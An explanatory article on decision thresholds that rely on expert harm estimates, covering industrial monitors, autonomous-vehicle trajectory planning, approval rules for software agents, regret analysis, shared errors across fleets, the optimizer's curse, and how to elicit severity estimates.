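# Reliability of Expert Harm Estimates Used in Autonomous Decisions

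## How a machine acts on expert estimates of harm

Some automated systems have to choose between acting against a possible danger, waiting, and asking a person. A monitor in a chemical plant can shut down a reactor when its sensors suggest a fault. A driverless car can brake or swerve. A software agent (a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by itself) can delete a database or wait for approval. Similar choices come up in automatic insulin dosing and in emergency medicine, where the program Protos dealt with treatment under time pressure.

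To choose well, a system needs figures for how likely the danger is, how bad the harm would be, how soon it would come and how much acting would help. Sensors rarely supply the last three, so the system's builders ask experts for them. A *harm estimate* is a number that an expert supplies for the severity or timing of a harm, or for the benefit of acting against it. Once the system is running, it uses the same estimate, including any error in it, in every decision it makes.

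### The inputs

The *probability of a threat*, $p$, is the chance that the danger is real, given what the system has observed. It usually comes from a detector or a statistical model, and it can change from minute to minute. Experts supply the other inputs, which mostly stay fixed between reviews.

*Severity*, $S$, is how bad the harm is if it happens and nobody intervenes. Timing is how soon the harm would come. It matters through the *cost of delay*, the benefit lost per unit of time before the system acts. The *benefit of acting*, $B$, is the harm averted when the system acts on a real threat, minus the cost of acting. The *cost of needless action*, $C$, is the loss when the system acts but there was no threat.

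### The basic rule

A system that acts gains $B$ with probability $p$ and loses $C$ with probability $1-p$. Acting is therefore better than not acting when

$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > p^* = \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

The quantity $p^*$ is the *action threshold*. Severity affects it only through $B$, because acting cannot avert more harm than would otherwise occur.

Suppose a monitor can automatically stop the industrial process it watches. If there is a fault and the process keeps running, the loss is 100 units. Stopping the process prevents that loss completely, but the lost production amounts to 10 units whether or not there was a fault.

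| | The fault is real | There is no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor stops the process | lose 10 | lose 10 |
| Monitor lets it run | lose 100 | lose 0 |

Stopping a real fault saves 100 − 10 units, so $B = 90$. A needless stop loses 10 units, so $C = 10$. The threshold is 10/(90 + 10), or 0.10, so the monitor should stop the process whenever the chance of a real fault is above 10%. If the chance is 5%, a stop has an expected gain of 4.5 units and an expected loss of 9.5, so the monitor should let the process run. If the chance is 20%, the expected gain is 18 units and the expected loss is 8, so the monitor should stop it.

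Medicine has used this rule for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates Pauker and Kassirer's classic version as 1/(1 + B/H), which equals C/(B + C), where H is the net harm of treating a healthy person. Both B and H are differences between the same patient's outcomes with and without treatment. It is easy to enter the raw severity, 100, by mistake instead of the difference, 90.

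With a threshold of 10%, nine out of ten stops made at exactly that probability are needless, which operators may not expect. An operator who sees a run of false alarms may conclude that the monitor is broken when it is working as the threshold implies. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (2024) gives the matching case for statins, drugs that reduce the risk of heart disease. A doctor who starts treatment at a 10% risk is counting the benefit to one patient who would have had a heart attack or similar event as equal to the harm to nine who would not. Anyone who chooses a threshold therefore also chooses a ratio of $B$ to $C$, knowingly or not.

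Thresholds vary a lot with the problem. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

The rule also requires $p$ to be calibrated. Under this assumption, *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) derives the threshold from the values of the four outcomes. When the monitor assigns a 10% probability to a fault, the fault should be real about one time in ten. If the true figure is 3%, the monitor will stop the process too often, even with perfect harm estimates.

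Experts can also count the same harm twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues show this happening when doctors define a disease by the very event that treatment should prevent, such as a recurrent blood clot. The clot is both the diagnosis and the bad outcome, so its risk enters the calculation through the probability and again through the value of the outcome. They propose treating the underlying condition as certain and applying the threshold to the risk of the event. Similarly, the monitor should ask for $S$ as the loss *given* that the fault happens. An engineer who lowers $S$ from 100 to 20 because faults are rare has already included $p$ in $S$. With the same 10-unit cost of stopping, the threshold then rises from 0.10 to 0.50.

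### Facts and value judgments

Some of these inputs are matters of fact, so later events could prove an expert wrong about them. They include whether a fault would rupture a vessel, how long a restart takes and whether a stop would come in time.

The 100 in the example might cover damaged equipment, an injured worker and a chemical spill in a river. To put these harms into one unit, somebody had to decide how many hours of lost production count as much as one injury. That rate, called a *trade-off weight*, is a value judgment, and engineering knowledge cannot make it correct.

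Djulbegovic and colleagues keep the two kinds of input apart in the formula itself:

$$p^* = \frac{RV_H \times H_{rx}}{RRR \times M}$$

Here $M$ is the risk of the bad outcome in an untreated patient who has the disease, $RRR$ is the fraction of that risk that treatment removes, and $H_{rx}$ is the risk of harm from the treatment. Trials can supply these three values but not $RV_H$, which is how bad the patient considers the treatment's harm to be relative to the disease's.

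Suppose that 20% of untreated patients with a disease suffer a serious event, that treatment prevents three-quarters of those events, and that it causes serious bleeding in 3% of the people who take it. A patient who minds both outcomes equally should accept treatment once the chance of having the disease passes 20%. For a patient who minds bleeding twice as much, the threshold is 40%. Neither patient is mistaken, because they differ only in how much they mind bleeding. But if an expert gives a single figure for $C$ that already includes that weight, nobody can later tell whether two experts disagree about how likely the harm is or how much it matters.

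### When the system can also ask

Many systems can get more information before they act. *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (2012) describes two further thresholds for this case, again from medicine. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, treats at once above the upper one, and tests first in between.

Suppose a technician can inspect the process for 2 units and is always right. If the inspection is instant, it is the best choice for any fault probability $p$ between about 0.02 and 0.80. If it takes ten minutes, and a real fault does 3 units of damage a minute during that time, the range shrinks to between about 0.03 and 0.20. This change in the timing estimate alone means that, at a 30% chance of a fault, the monitor should stop the process without asking anyone.

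### A car that scores its paths

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that uses harm estimates each time it chooses a path. At each time step, the planner generates many candidate paths. For each path, it calculates the risk to every road user by multiplying the probability of a collision by the estimated harm from it. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. Harm ranges from 0, where nobody is hurt, to 1, the greatest possible harm.

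The researchers got the harm number by fitting a statistical curve to US crash records. The curve gives the probability of an injury graded MAIS3+, a medical category for serious injuries and worse, based on the area of impact and the change of speed in the collision. The change of speed depends on the masses, speeds and angle of the two parties. The researchers used one curve for cars and trucks and another for pedestrians and cyclists.

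Estimating harm from crash data still required judgment. The researchers left out property damage, age and gender, and chose not to rank death against a life-long injury. Because MAIS3+ covers both, a crash that would almost certainly kill someone scores close to 1, as does one that would almost certainly cause a grave but survivable injury.

The planner rejects paths above a *maximum acceptable risk* if others are available. It then picks the path with the lowest sum of risk, discomfort and lost travel time. The risk term is a weighted mix of ethical principles. One averages the risk over everybody, one penalises unequal risks, one counts only the worst possible harm regardless of its probability, and one discounts the risk to people who created the danger.

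The weights given to the principles can reverse a decision. Suppose one path has a 2% chance of a collision with harm 0.5, and another has a 0.4% chance of a collision with harm 0.9. Multiplying probability by harm gives risks of 0.010 and 0.0036, which favours the second path. Comparing only the worst possible harm favours the first. The weights also determine how much an error in the harm estimate matters. The averaging principle multiplies an error in the 0.9 by 0.004, so the error has almost no effect, while the worst-harm principle counts it in full.

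Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to social consensus. For their test, they set the weights equal, left out the responsibility discount and ran 2,000 simulated scenarios. They compared their planner with a "selfish" one that minimises only its own car's risk and a standard one that ignores risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, those to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower under their planner than under the selfish one, while those to the car itself were similar. The simulated crashes gave weaker support, since total harm to other road users was about the same under both planners. The researchers attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The simulated traffic also did not react to the car. The test provides fair evidence that the planner shifts risk in the intended direction, but it does not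 show whether the planner's harm estimates match real injuries.

### Approval rules for software agents

With software agents, the danger usually lies in the action itself, such as deleting a customer database, whereas an action like stopping a reactor prevents harm. The relevant probability is then the chance that the proposed action is wrong, and the cautious option is to hold the action and ask for approval. However, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who get too many requests approve them by reflex.

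The simplest rule is to ask the user for approval every time. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that users of OpenAI's Dots, agents that can shop for them, review the items and the total and approve each purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. A more selective arrangement, which *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists as common, lets the agent run freely until a risk signal appears, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence.

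Few of these rules contain an explicit probability or cost. They sort actions into classes instead. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes five criteria for software that writes, defends and tests code:

- consequence, the severity of the harm if the action is wrong
- reversibility, whether and how quickly someone can undo it
- time-criticality, the time available for the decision relative to the time a competent person needs to review it
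- verifiability, whether an independent check exists
- adversarial exposure, whether an attacker can shape what the agent sees

Ghanem gives reversibility the most importance. An agent may cut off a production server without approval only if the owner has tested automatic restoration. When there is no time for review, either the agent acts within limits that a responsible person set beforehand, or the action is not automated at all. The proposal is conceptual and not supported by an experiment, and Ghanem notes that physical systems, where actions often cannot be undone, would need separate treatment. The proposal also still relies on a harm estimate, expressed as "low" or "high" instead of a number, and each organisation sets its own cut-offs for these terms.

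The company Dayos has put such a scheme into practice. It scored every type of internal IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review each step, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media regulator.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | password resets, status inquiries | resolve them alone, with audits every two weeks |
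| 30% | failed connections, changes to account charts | diagnose and propose, then wait for an engineer |
| 10% | security changes, production deployments | nothing |

IMDA also recommends refusing an action by default when the human supervisor is unreachable. That makes sense when the action itself could cause the harm. For the industrial monitor, it would be a mistake at any probability above 10%, because doing nothing lets the fault continue.

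Some developers have moved the sorting to another program. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding agent whose commands pass through an automatic check meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. To compare sessions afterwards, Anthropic had a model grade harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file is a 0, deleting rows from a production database a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code a 10. Such grades can rank actions, but they cannot go straight into the threshold formula, because it needs benefits and harms in the same unit and the scale doesn't specify how much worse a 10 is than a 7.

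### Why experts supply the numbers

Measurements would be better than expert estimates, and the car planner could draw on crash records, but many harms have no comparable records because they are too rare, too new or too poorly understood. *Recommended methods for the collection of clinical expert judgment in rare diseases* (2025) describes drug assessments in which trial data are so limited that clinicians' judgment must fill the gaps. *Expert elicitation on ultrafine particles* covers the health effects of ultrafine particles in the air, which are an example of a harm that is too new or too poorly understood.

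In other cases, the experiment would be unethical or take too long. *Expert Elicitation for Latent Growth Curve Models* mentions a project that asked experts for the death rate among HIV-positive children with tuberculosis who receive no treatment. Its other examples include the long-term behaviour of nuclear waste stores.

Getting such numbers properly takes *elicitation*, a planned procedure for obtaining experts' estimates and how uncertain they are. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* argues that the judgments should be explicit, so that whoever relies on them can be accountable for the decision. Elicitation is slow and expensive. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, advises against using it in place of data that already exist or that assessors could reasonably collect,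 and recommends it mainly for the quantities that most affect an assessment's result. For the monitor, this means finding out which of the figures 100, 90 and 10 could change a decision before asking anyone to improve them.

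## Working out how much a wrong estimate changes a single decision

Anyone who knows the threshold formula can work out how much an error in a harm estimate matters before interviewing a single expert. Dividing $p^*$ by $1-p^*$ turns the threshold into odds:

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{C}{B}$$

The threshold depends only on the ratio of $C$ to $B$, so an expert who doubles both doesn't change it. An expert who gets $C$ right but estimates $B$ at $k$ times its true value divides the threshold odds by $k$.

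For the monitor, $B$ is 90 and $C$ is 10, so the correct odds are 1 to 9. Suppose an engineer estimates the loss from a fault at 40 units instead of 100. Subtracting the 10 units lost by stopping leaves a $B$ of 30, a third of the correct value. The odds rise to 1 to 3, and the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.25. If the engineer instead estimates the loss at 280, $B$ is 270, three times the correct value. The odds fall to 1 to 27, and the threshold falls to 0.036. Errors in timing also change $B$, which shifts the threshold.

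Many errors change nothing. For an alarm with probability $p$, the monitor changes its decision only if the expert's figure for $B$ crosses $C(1-p)/p$.

| Chance of a real fault | Right decision | Figure for $B$ that reverses it | Error needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | let it run | above 190 | overstating 2.1 times |
| 9% | let it run | above 101 | overstating by 12% |
| 20% | stop | below 40 | understating 2.25 times |
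| 50% | stop | below 10 | understating 9 times |

A builder with a log of past alarms can therefore find out roughly how accurate $B$ has to be. If nearly every alarm has a probability above 50%, a very rough estimate of $B$ is enough.

### What a wrong threshold costs

*Regret* is the value lost by acting on a wrong estimate instead of the right one. The net value of stopping the process is $90p - 10(1-p)$, or $100p - 10$. The monitor's regret is $|100p - 10|$ if it makes the wrong choice and zero if it makes the right one, however bad the estimate was.

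With the threshold at 0.25, the monitor wrongly lets the process run whenever $p$ is between 0.10 and 0.25. The resulting loss is 1 unit when $p$ is 0.11 and 14 units when $p$ is 0.24. With the threshold at 0.036, the monitor wrongly stops the process when $p$ is between 0.036 and 0.10, for a loss of at most about 6.4 units.

To get an average, one has to know how often each probability comes up. Suppose that $p$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and write $\hat p$ for the threshold that the monitor actually uses. Adding up the regret between the two thresholds gives

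$$\left|\int_{p^*}^{\hat p} (B+C)(p-p^*)\,dp\right| = \frac{B+C}{2}\,(\hat p - p^*)^2.$$

$B$ and $C$ here are the true values. The loss per alarm is 50 × 0.15² = 1.125 units for the understatement and 50 × 0.064² ≈ 0.21 units for the overstatement.

The difference in losses is larger for extreme errors. If an expert exaggerates $B$ without limit, the monitor stops at every alarm and loses only 0.5 units per alarm. If the expert puts $B$ at zero, the monitor never stops and loses 40.5 units per alarm. The threefold understatement therefore causes a greater loss than ignoring the sensors and stopping every time.

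The number of wrong decisions is a poor guide to the damage. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) proposes dividing the regret by the largest possible regret, which is the regret from getting every case wrong. For the monitor, that maximum is 41 units per alarm. The understatement makes the monitor misjudge 15% of alarms, but the resulting regret is only 2.7% of the maximum because most of the misjudged alarms are close calls.

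### Which error is safer

These averages assume that $p$ is spread evenly across alarms, which is true at few plants. Under that assumption, an expert in doubt should exaggerate the benefit of acting.

Suppose instead that every alarm has a 5% chance of being real. The monitor should then let the process run each time. With $B$ overstated at 270, it stops the process each time and loses 5 units per alarm. With $B$ understated at 30, it lets the process run and loses nothing. In a plant where every alarm has a 20% chance of being real, understating $B$ is the error that causes a loss.

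| Chance of a real fault | Regret per alarm if $B$ is put at 30 | Regret per alarm if $B$ is put at 270 |
|---|---|---|
| spread evenly from 0 to 100% | 1.125 | 0.21 |
| always 5% | 0 | 5 |
| always 20% | 10 | 0 |
| spread evenly from 9% to 11% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The safer direction in which to err depends on which cases the system meets. Operators should worry about exaggerated benefits if their plant has many weak alarms, and about understated ones if its detector rarely goes off without good reason.

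Some designs favour acting when an estimate is uncertain. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same cost-ratio threshold to alerts in a security operations centre, where analysts investigate possible attacks on computer systems. It adds a safety rule that passes very uncertain alerts to an analyst even if their probability is a little below the threshold. A rule like this loses little close to the threshold. The monitor would lose 1 unit by stopping the process at 9%, compared with 7 units at 3%.

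In other settings the cautious choice is to assume a low harm. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, derive a rule for when to use a software agent instead of a simple chat assistant. If the agent takes more time and effort, its success rate must be higher by at least that extra burden divided by the average harm of a failure. With an extra burden of 2 units and an average harm of 20, the agent must succeed 10 percentage points more often. If the average harm is 10 instead, the required improvement doubles to 20 points, and if it is 40, the requirement falls to 5. They recommend using the low end of the harm estimate, which requires a larger improvement from the agent. This protects the user from choosing an agent that isn't worth the extra time and effort, but it also keeps the user on the less reliable tool if failures are in fact very harmful.

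### Flat maxima

Average regret grows with the square of the shift in the threshold, so small shifts add very little regret. With probabilities spread evenly, a threshold wrong by one percentage point gives the monitor an average regret of 0.005 units per alarm, and one wrong by ten points gives 0.5. A graph of expected value against the threshold is nearly level around its peak, which decision analysts call a *flat maximum*.

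Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, calculated how much a poor decision rule lowers expected winnings in perception experiments. For example, a participant might judge which of two objects is brighter and earn a cent for each right answer. The best rule is to pick an object when its chance of being brighter is above 50%. If the probabilities are spread evenly, a participant who uses any cutoff between 25% and 75% loses no more than about 8% of the expected winnings. Even a participant who picks a new cutoff at random each time loses no more than 12%.

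Winterfeldt and Edwards conclude that eliciting exactly the right probabilities and payoffs is unimportant, though they note that 1% of a very large stake is still a lot of money. Their conclusion has other limits too. If it held everywhere, most of the effort that goes into harm estimates would be wasted.

The argument needs a continuous choice, meaning either many closely spaced actions or a movable cutoff that the system applies to many cases. Farmers have the first kind. Pannell Discussions' *Thinking like an economist 24* (2006), by the economist David Pannell, gives the example of spreading lime on acidic soil in Western Australia. The most profitable rate was 2.7 tonnes per hectare, but any rate from 1.8 to 4.3 came within 5% of the best payoff. Spreading none was far worse, so an error matters much more if it leads a farmer to skip liming than if it raises the rate from 2.7 tonnes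 to 3.5.

The monitor can only stop the process or let it run, so it always faces a two-way choice, like the farmer deciding whether to apply lime. Errors in the estimate change its losses little only on average, over many alarms with different probabilities. For a single alarm at 24%, the threefold understatement adds 14 units of loss.

Alarm probabilities may also cluster near the threshold, which makes large errors in $B$ less harmful but small errors more harmful. Winterfeldt and Edwards say that clustering makes the curve even flatter, and this is true for large errors. If every alarm has a probability between 9% and 11%, no wrong decision can lose more than 1 unit, and even a threefold error in $B$ loses only 0.25 units per alarm on average. But suppose an engineer estimates the loss from a fault at 90 instead of 100, which moves the threshold to 0.111. With probabilities spread evenly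 from 0 to 1, that error loses about 0.006 units per alarm on average. With probabilities between 9% and 11%, it reverses the decision on every alarm above 10% and loses an average of 0.25 units per alarm, about 40 times as much.

Irreversible outcomes are a harder problem. When the monitor lets the process run at 24%, the regret of 14 units is an average. Running saves 10 units about three times in four, and the rest of the time it loses 90 more than stopping would have. A company with many plants can absorb those losses. If the fault kills somebody or destroys the company's only plant, later savings can't make up for it, so the flat curve offers little reassurance.

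### One number in many machines

In May 2024 a driverless Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to be present for such a collision, and one was that the car's perception system had given the pole a low damage score. The recall covered 672 vehicles, which ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates* describes as the entire fleet. The score came from the perception system, but an expert's estimate would also reach every car once it was in the software. Waymo distributed the fix just as easily, updating the software in every affected car between May 29 and June 3.

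Errors cancel out across a large number of machines only if the machines make different errors. Suppose 100 plants each have one alarm at 20%, and any engineer is equally likely to understate or overstate $B$ threefold. If each plant asks its own engineer, about half the plants wrongly let the process run, and the total regret is close to 500 units. If all 100 plants copy one engineer's figure, the total is either 0 or 1,000. The expected regret is 500 units in both cases, but with the copied figure the actual total is always 500 units above or below that.

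In between are machines whose errors are partly shared. If each error has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of $\sigma$, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then the average of $n$ errors has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

If the errors of 100 machines are uncorrelated, the average error has a tenth of the spread of a single one. If their correlation is 0.3, the average has 55% of that spread, and adding more machines barely lowers it. When every machine copies the same number, the correlation $\rho$ is 1, so the number of machines makes no difference. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with stating this formally in 2021 for institutions that all use the same model to classify people or cases.

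An operator who asks two strong models for a severity figure may learn little from the second answer, even if the models come from different suppliers, because both may make similar errors. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studied agents built on language models in financial markets and found that two highly capable models from different companies had more closely correlated errors than two weak models from the same company.

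Shared errors also do extra damage when harm grows faster than the number of machines in error. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) models farms that follow the same advice, where the cost to everyone else rises with the square of the total excess or shortfall of fertilizer. If 100 farms are each wrong by one unit in random directions, the square of the total averages 100, but if they are all wrong in the same direction, it is 10,000. The same could happen with the monitor. One needless stop loses 10 units of production, but if 100 plants that supply the same customers stop at once, the shortage could make the loss from each stop much larger, and $C$ would then be wrong as well.

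There is still a case for copying one estimate across many plants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts several of the usual objections to using one algorithm everywhere, but finds that a variety of algorithms gives better information, provided that the single algorithm is only about as good as each of the alternatives. One carefully obtained estimate may well be better than 100 careless ones, but its owner has to check it more thoroughly than a figure that only one plant will use.

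### The optimizer's curse

A system that chooses among several actions has another problem, even if its experts are right on average. Suppose the monitor can either stop the process or vent the vessel. Each action has a true benefit of 90 and does the same harm if it is unnecessary. An expert estimates each benefit separately and is equally likely to say 60 or 120, so neither estimate is biased.

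The monitor picks the action with the higher estimate. Three times in four, at least one of the two estimates is 120, so the chosen action has an average estimate of 105, although its true benefit is always 90. The choice itself does no harm here because the two actions are equally good. But a $B$ of 120 lowers the threshold from 0.10 to 0.077, so the monitor usually acts on weaker evidence than it should.

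James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a short proof. Let $v$ be an option's true value and $\hat v$ its estimate. Call the option with the highest estimate $i$ and the option that is truly best $j$. Then

$$\hat v_i - v_i \;\ge\; \hat v_i - v_j \;\ge\; \hat v_j - v_j.$$

The first step holds because no option is truly better than $j$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than $i$. If the estimates are right on average, the last term averages zero, so the first term averages at least zero. The chosen option is therefore, on average, no better than its estimate.

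The estimate for the chosen option tends to exceed its true value by more when there are more options. If the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. If experts' errors have a standard deviation of 30 units, the estimated benefit of an action chosen from ten is about 46 units too high on average.

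The overestimate shrinks when the options really differ, but more slowly than people first thought. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced their original figures for three options after finding an error in their simulation. The gaps and overestimates below are in standard deviations of the estimates.

| Gap between one option and the next best | Average overestimate, as first published | Corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
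|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

Correlation between the estimates helps here, unlike in the fleet. If the estimated benefits of stopping and venting both depend on the same severity figure, they will tend to be high or low together. With perfect correlation, the average estimate of the chosen action goes back to 90. The error in the severity figure remains and still moves the threshold.

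*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows, for experiments that compare treatments, that overestimating the chosen action is different from choosing the wrong one. Suppose a system chooses an action with an estimated benefit of 120 and a true benefit of 80, when another action would have given 90. The estimate is 40 too high, but the regret from choosing wrongly is only 10. In the paper's simulations, uncorrected estimates worked well for picking the best treatment but could badly overstate its benefit. The monitor has to rank its actions and then put the top action's benefit into the threshold formula, so it needs both a good ranking and an accurate estimate of that benefit.

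Checking a system's choices against the estimates it used to make them will not reveal that those estimates are wrong. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, in which no method could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. A common evaluation method still showed gains of around 60%, because it relied on a model's predictions for the assignments that had never happened. Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions that they found in the journal *Management Science*, all but two relied on this kind of evaluation. Using separate data to choose and to evaluate does not reliably prevent false gains, since a model can be systematically wrong on both sets. Similarly, an expert who supplied the monitor's benefit figures could repeat the same mistake when later reviewing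 its decisions on paper.

Smith and Winkler propose correcting each estimate by moving it towards the value expected beforehand. Suppose actions of this kind have an average benefit of 90, and their true benefits vary as much as the experts' errors do. If both follow a normal distribution, an estimate of 120 should count as 105. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply those distributions. For a new kind of harm there may be no past cases to take them from, so the builder would have to ask experts for them too.

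## Asking how severe the harm would be

Suppose the monitor's builder finds that changing the estimated loss from a fault, currently 100 units, could change many decisions, and asks an engineer for a better estimate. The question "How serious would a fault be?" is too vague, because the engineer could answer with a score out of ten, a repair bill or a story about the last accident, and only the repair bill would be useful in the threshold formula.

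### Writing the question

A usable question specifies the outcome, who or what is affected, the period and the unit. For the monitor, it might read: "Suppose the cooling valve sticks while the process runs at full load, and nobody stops it. How much would the company lose in repairs, clean-up and lost production over the following twelve months, in dollars at today's prices?" The words "suppose" and "nobody stops it" are there so that the expert doesn't lower the estimate to allow for the chance that the valve won't stick or that someone will step in.

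When a question leaves details unspecified, experts fill them in differently. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines why organisations give different severity scores to the same security flaw. One entry in a public list can cover both a difficult attack and an easy one, with different effects. One organisation scored such an entry by its highest-impact scenario, while others may blend all the scenarios into one score. Both scores can be correct given the information in the entry. Similarly, an engineer asked about "a fault" could take it to mean a stuck valve or a burst vessel.

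Severity ratings can be meaningless if the scale leaves out those who would be harmed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study in which 272 experts judged 24 risks from AI. The study used the Delphi method, a survey in rounds in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and can revise their own. One of the risks was the mistreatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer. None of the ten kinds of harm in the severity table covered harm to an AI system, so the instructions told experts to adapt the column on human rights. Several experts wrote that their ratings reflected doubts about the framing rather than a view of how much the risk mattered. The researchers left this risk out of their main charts.

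The question also has to include an assumption about what everyone else will do. Saeri and colleagues asked for a second set of ratings that assumed governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against the risks. They deliberately kept the description short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. For the monitor, a question that includes the condition "nobody stops it" should make clear whether "nobody" includes an operator in the control room.

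### Choosing a unit

Natural units are things an expert can picture and others can later count, such as people injured, litres spilled or hours of lost production. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses them to track harm from AI. A language model reads each incident report and gives lower and upper bounds for the harm, as whole numbers in a stated unit. The same format would suit a human expert, because a later count can show that an engineer's estimate of "between two and six people injured" was wrong, which it could hardly do for an estimate of "serious".

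When a fault would cause several kinds of harm, somebody has to convert them into one unit. Common choices are money and the quality-adjusted life year, which is a year of life weighted by how healthy the person is during it. Either conversion requires a trade-off weight, so it is safer to have the engineer estimate each harm in its natural units first, then convert the estimates in a separate step that others can inspect.

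Rating scales are quick to use and can cover harms that are hard to count, such as a loss of privacy. But the conversion between kinds of harm is built into the scale, where few people will notice it. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, gives the example of Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, which engineers use to list the ways a product can fail. Its severity scale runs from 1 to 10 and covers annoyances as well as failures of secondary functions, primary functions and safety, so whoever drew up the scale decided how many ranks lie between an annoyance and an injury.

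### Insensitivity to scope

People's judgments of harm often rise very little with the number of victims, an effect called *insensitivity to scope*. In *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked separate groups how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in waste-oil ponds. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average by 10%.

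The experiment is limited as evidence about experts because the participants were members of the public, and they stated a price rather than an estimate of damage. Participants also read that even the largest number of birds was only about 2% of the population, so some may have responded to that percentage. But an engineer who judges severity by overall impression could make the same mistake.

If an expert's severity estimate barely rises with the number of people at risk, the monitor could fail to act when it should. For example, a fault that threatens one worker might have a severity of 100 units and an action threshold of 10%. If the engineer rates a similar fault that threatens 100 workers only 10% higher, at 110 units, the threshold falls to 9.1%. If harm grows in proportion to the number of workers, the severity is 10,000 units and the threshold should be 0.1%. The builder can guard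 against this error by asking separately how many people would be hurt and how badly each would be hurt, then multiplying. Experts who think total harm does not grow in proportion to the number of people can then say so openly.

### What an ordinal scale hides

Saeri and colleagues used a five-level *ordinal scale*, meaning that the levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. They described each level for each of ten kinds of harm. The descriptions for two of these kinds read roughly as follows.

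| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | minor injuries at most | under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | more than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

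These descriptions are far better than bare labels, but each level still covers a very wide range of losses. If one of the monitor's units is worth $10,000, a loss of 100 units is $1 million, the very top of "minor". A loss of 20 units is also minor, but it would raise the action threshold to 50%. A loss of 5 units is minor too, but the monitor should never stop the process to prevent it, because stopping costs 10 units. An engineer could choose the right level and the builder still wouldn't know when the monitor should act.

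Each expert in the study divided 100 percentage points among the five levels, which preserves a lot of information about uncertainty. Reducing the answer to one number discards much of that information. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an online chart of the results, explains its averages with an example in which the levels from negligible to catastrophic receive 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%. Numbering the levels from 1 to 5 and taking the weighted average gives 2.55.

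That calculation treats the step from severe to catastrophic as no bigger than the step from negligible to minor. If each level is instead ten times worse than the last, and negligible harm counts as 1 unit, the same answers give

$$0.2(1) + 0.3(10) + 0.3(100) + 0.15(1{,}000) + 0.05(10{,}000) \approx 683,$$

and 500 of those units come from the 5% chance of catastrophe.

| How much worse each level is than the last | Average | Share due to the 5% chance of catastrophe |
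|---|---|---|
| 1 point, as in the chart | 2.55 | 10% |
| 2 times | 4.0 | 20% |
| 10 times | 683 | 73% |
| 100 times | 5.15 million | 97% |

The factor of 10 is only an illustration. The study's financial levels are mostly about 100 times apart, which suggests that the last row fits its descriptions better. Suppose an expert becomes more worried and moves five percentage points of probability from severe to catastrophic. The chart's average rises only from 2.55 to 2.60, but with tenfold steps the expected harm rises by 66%.

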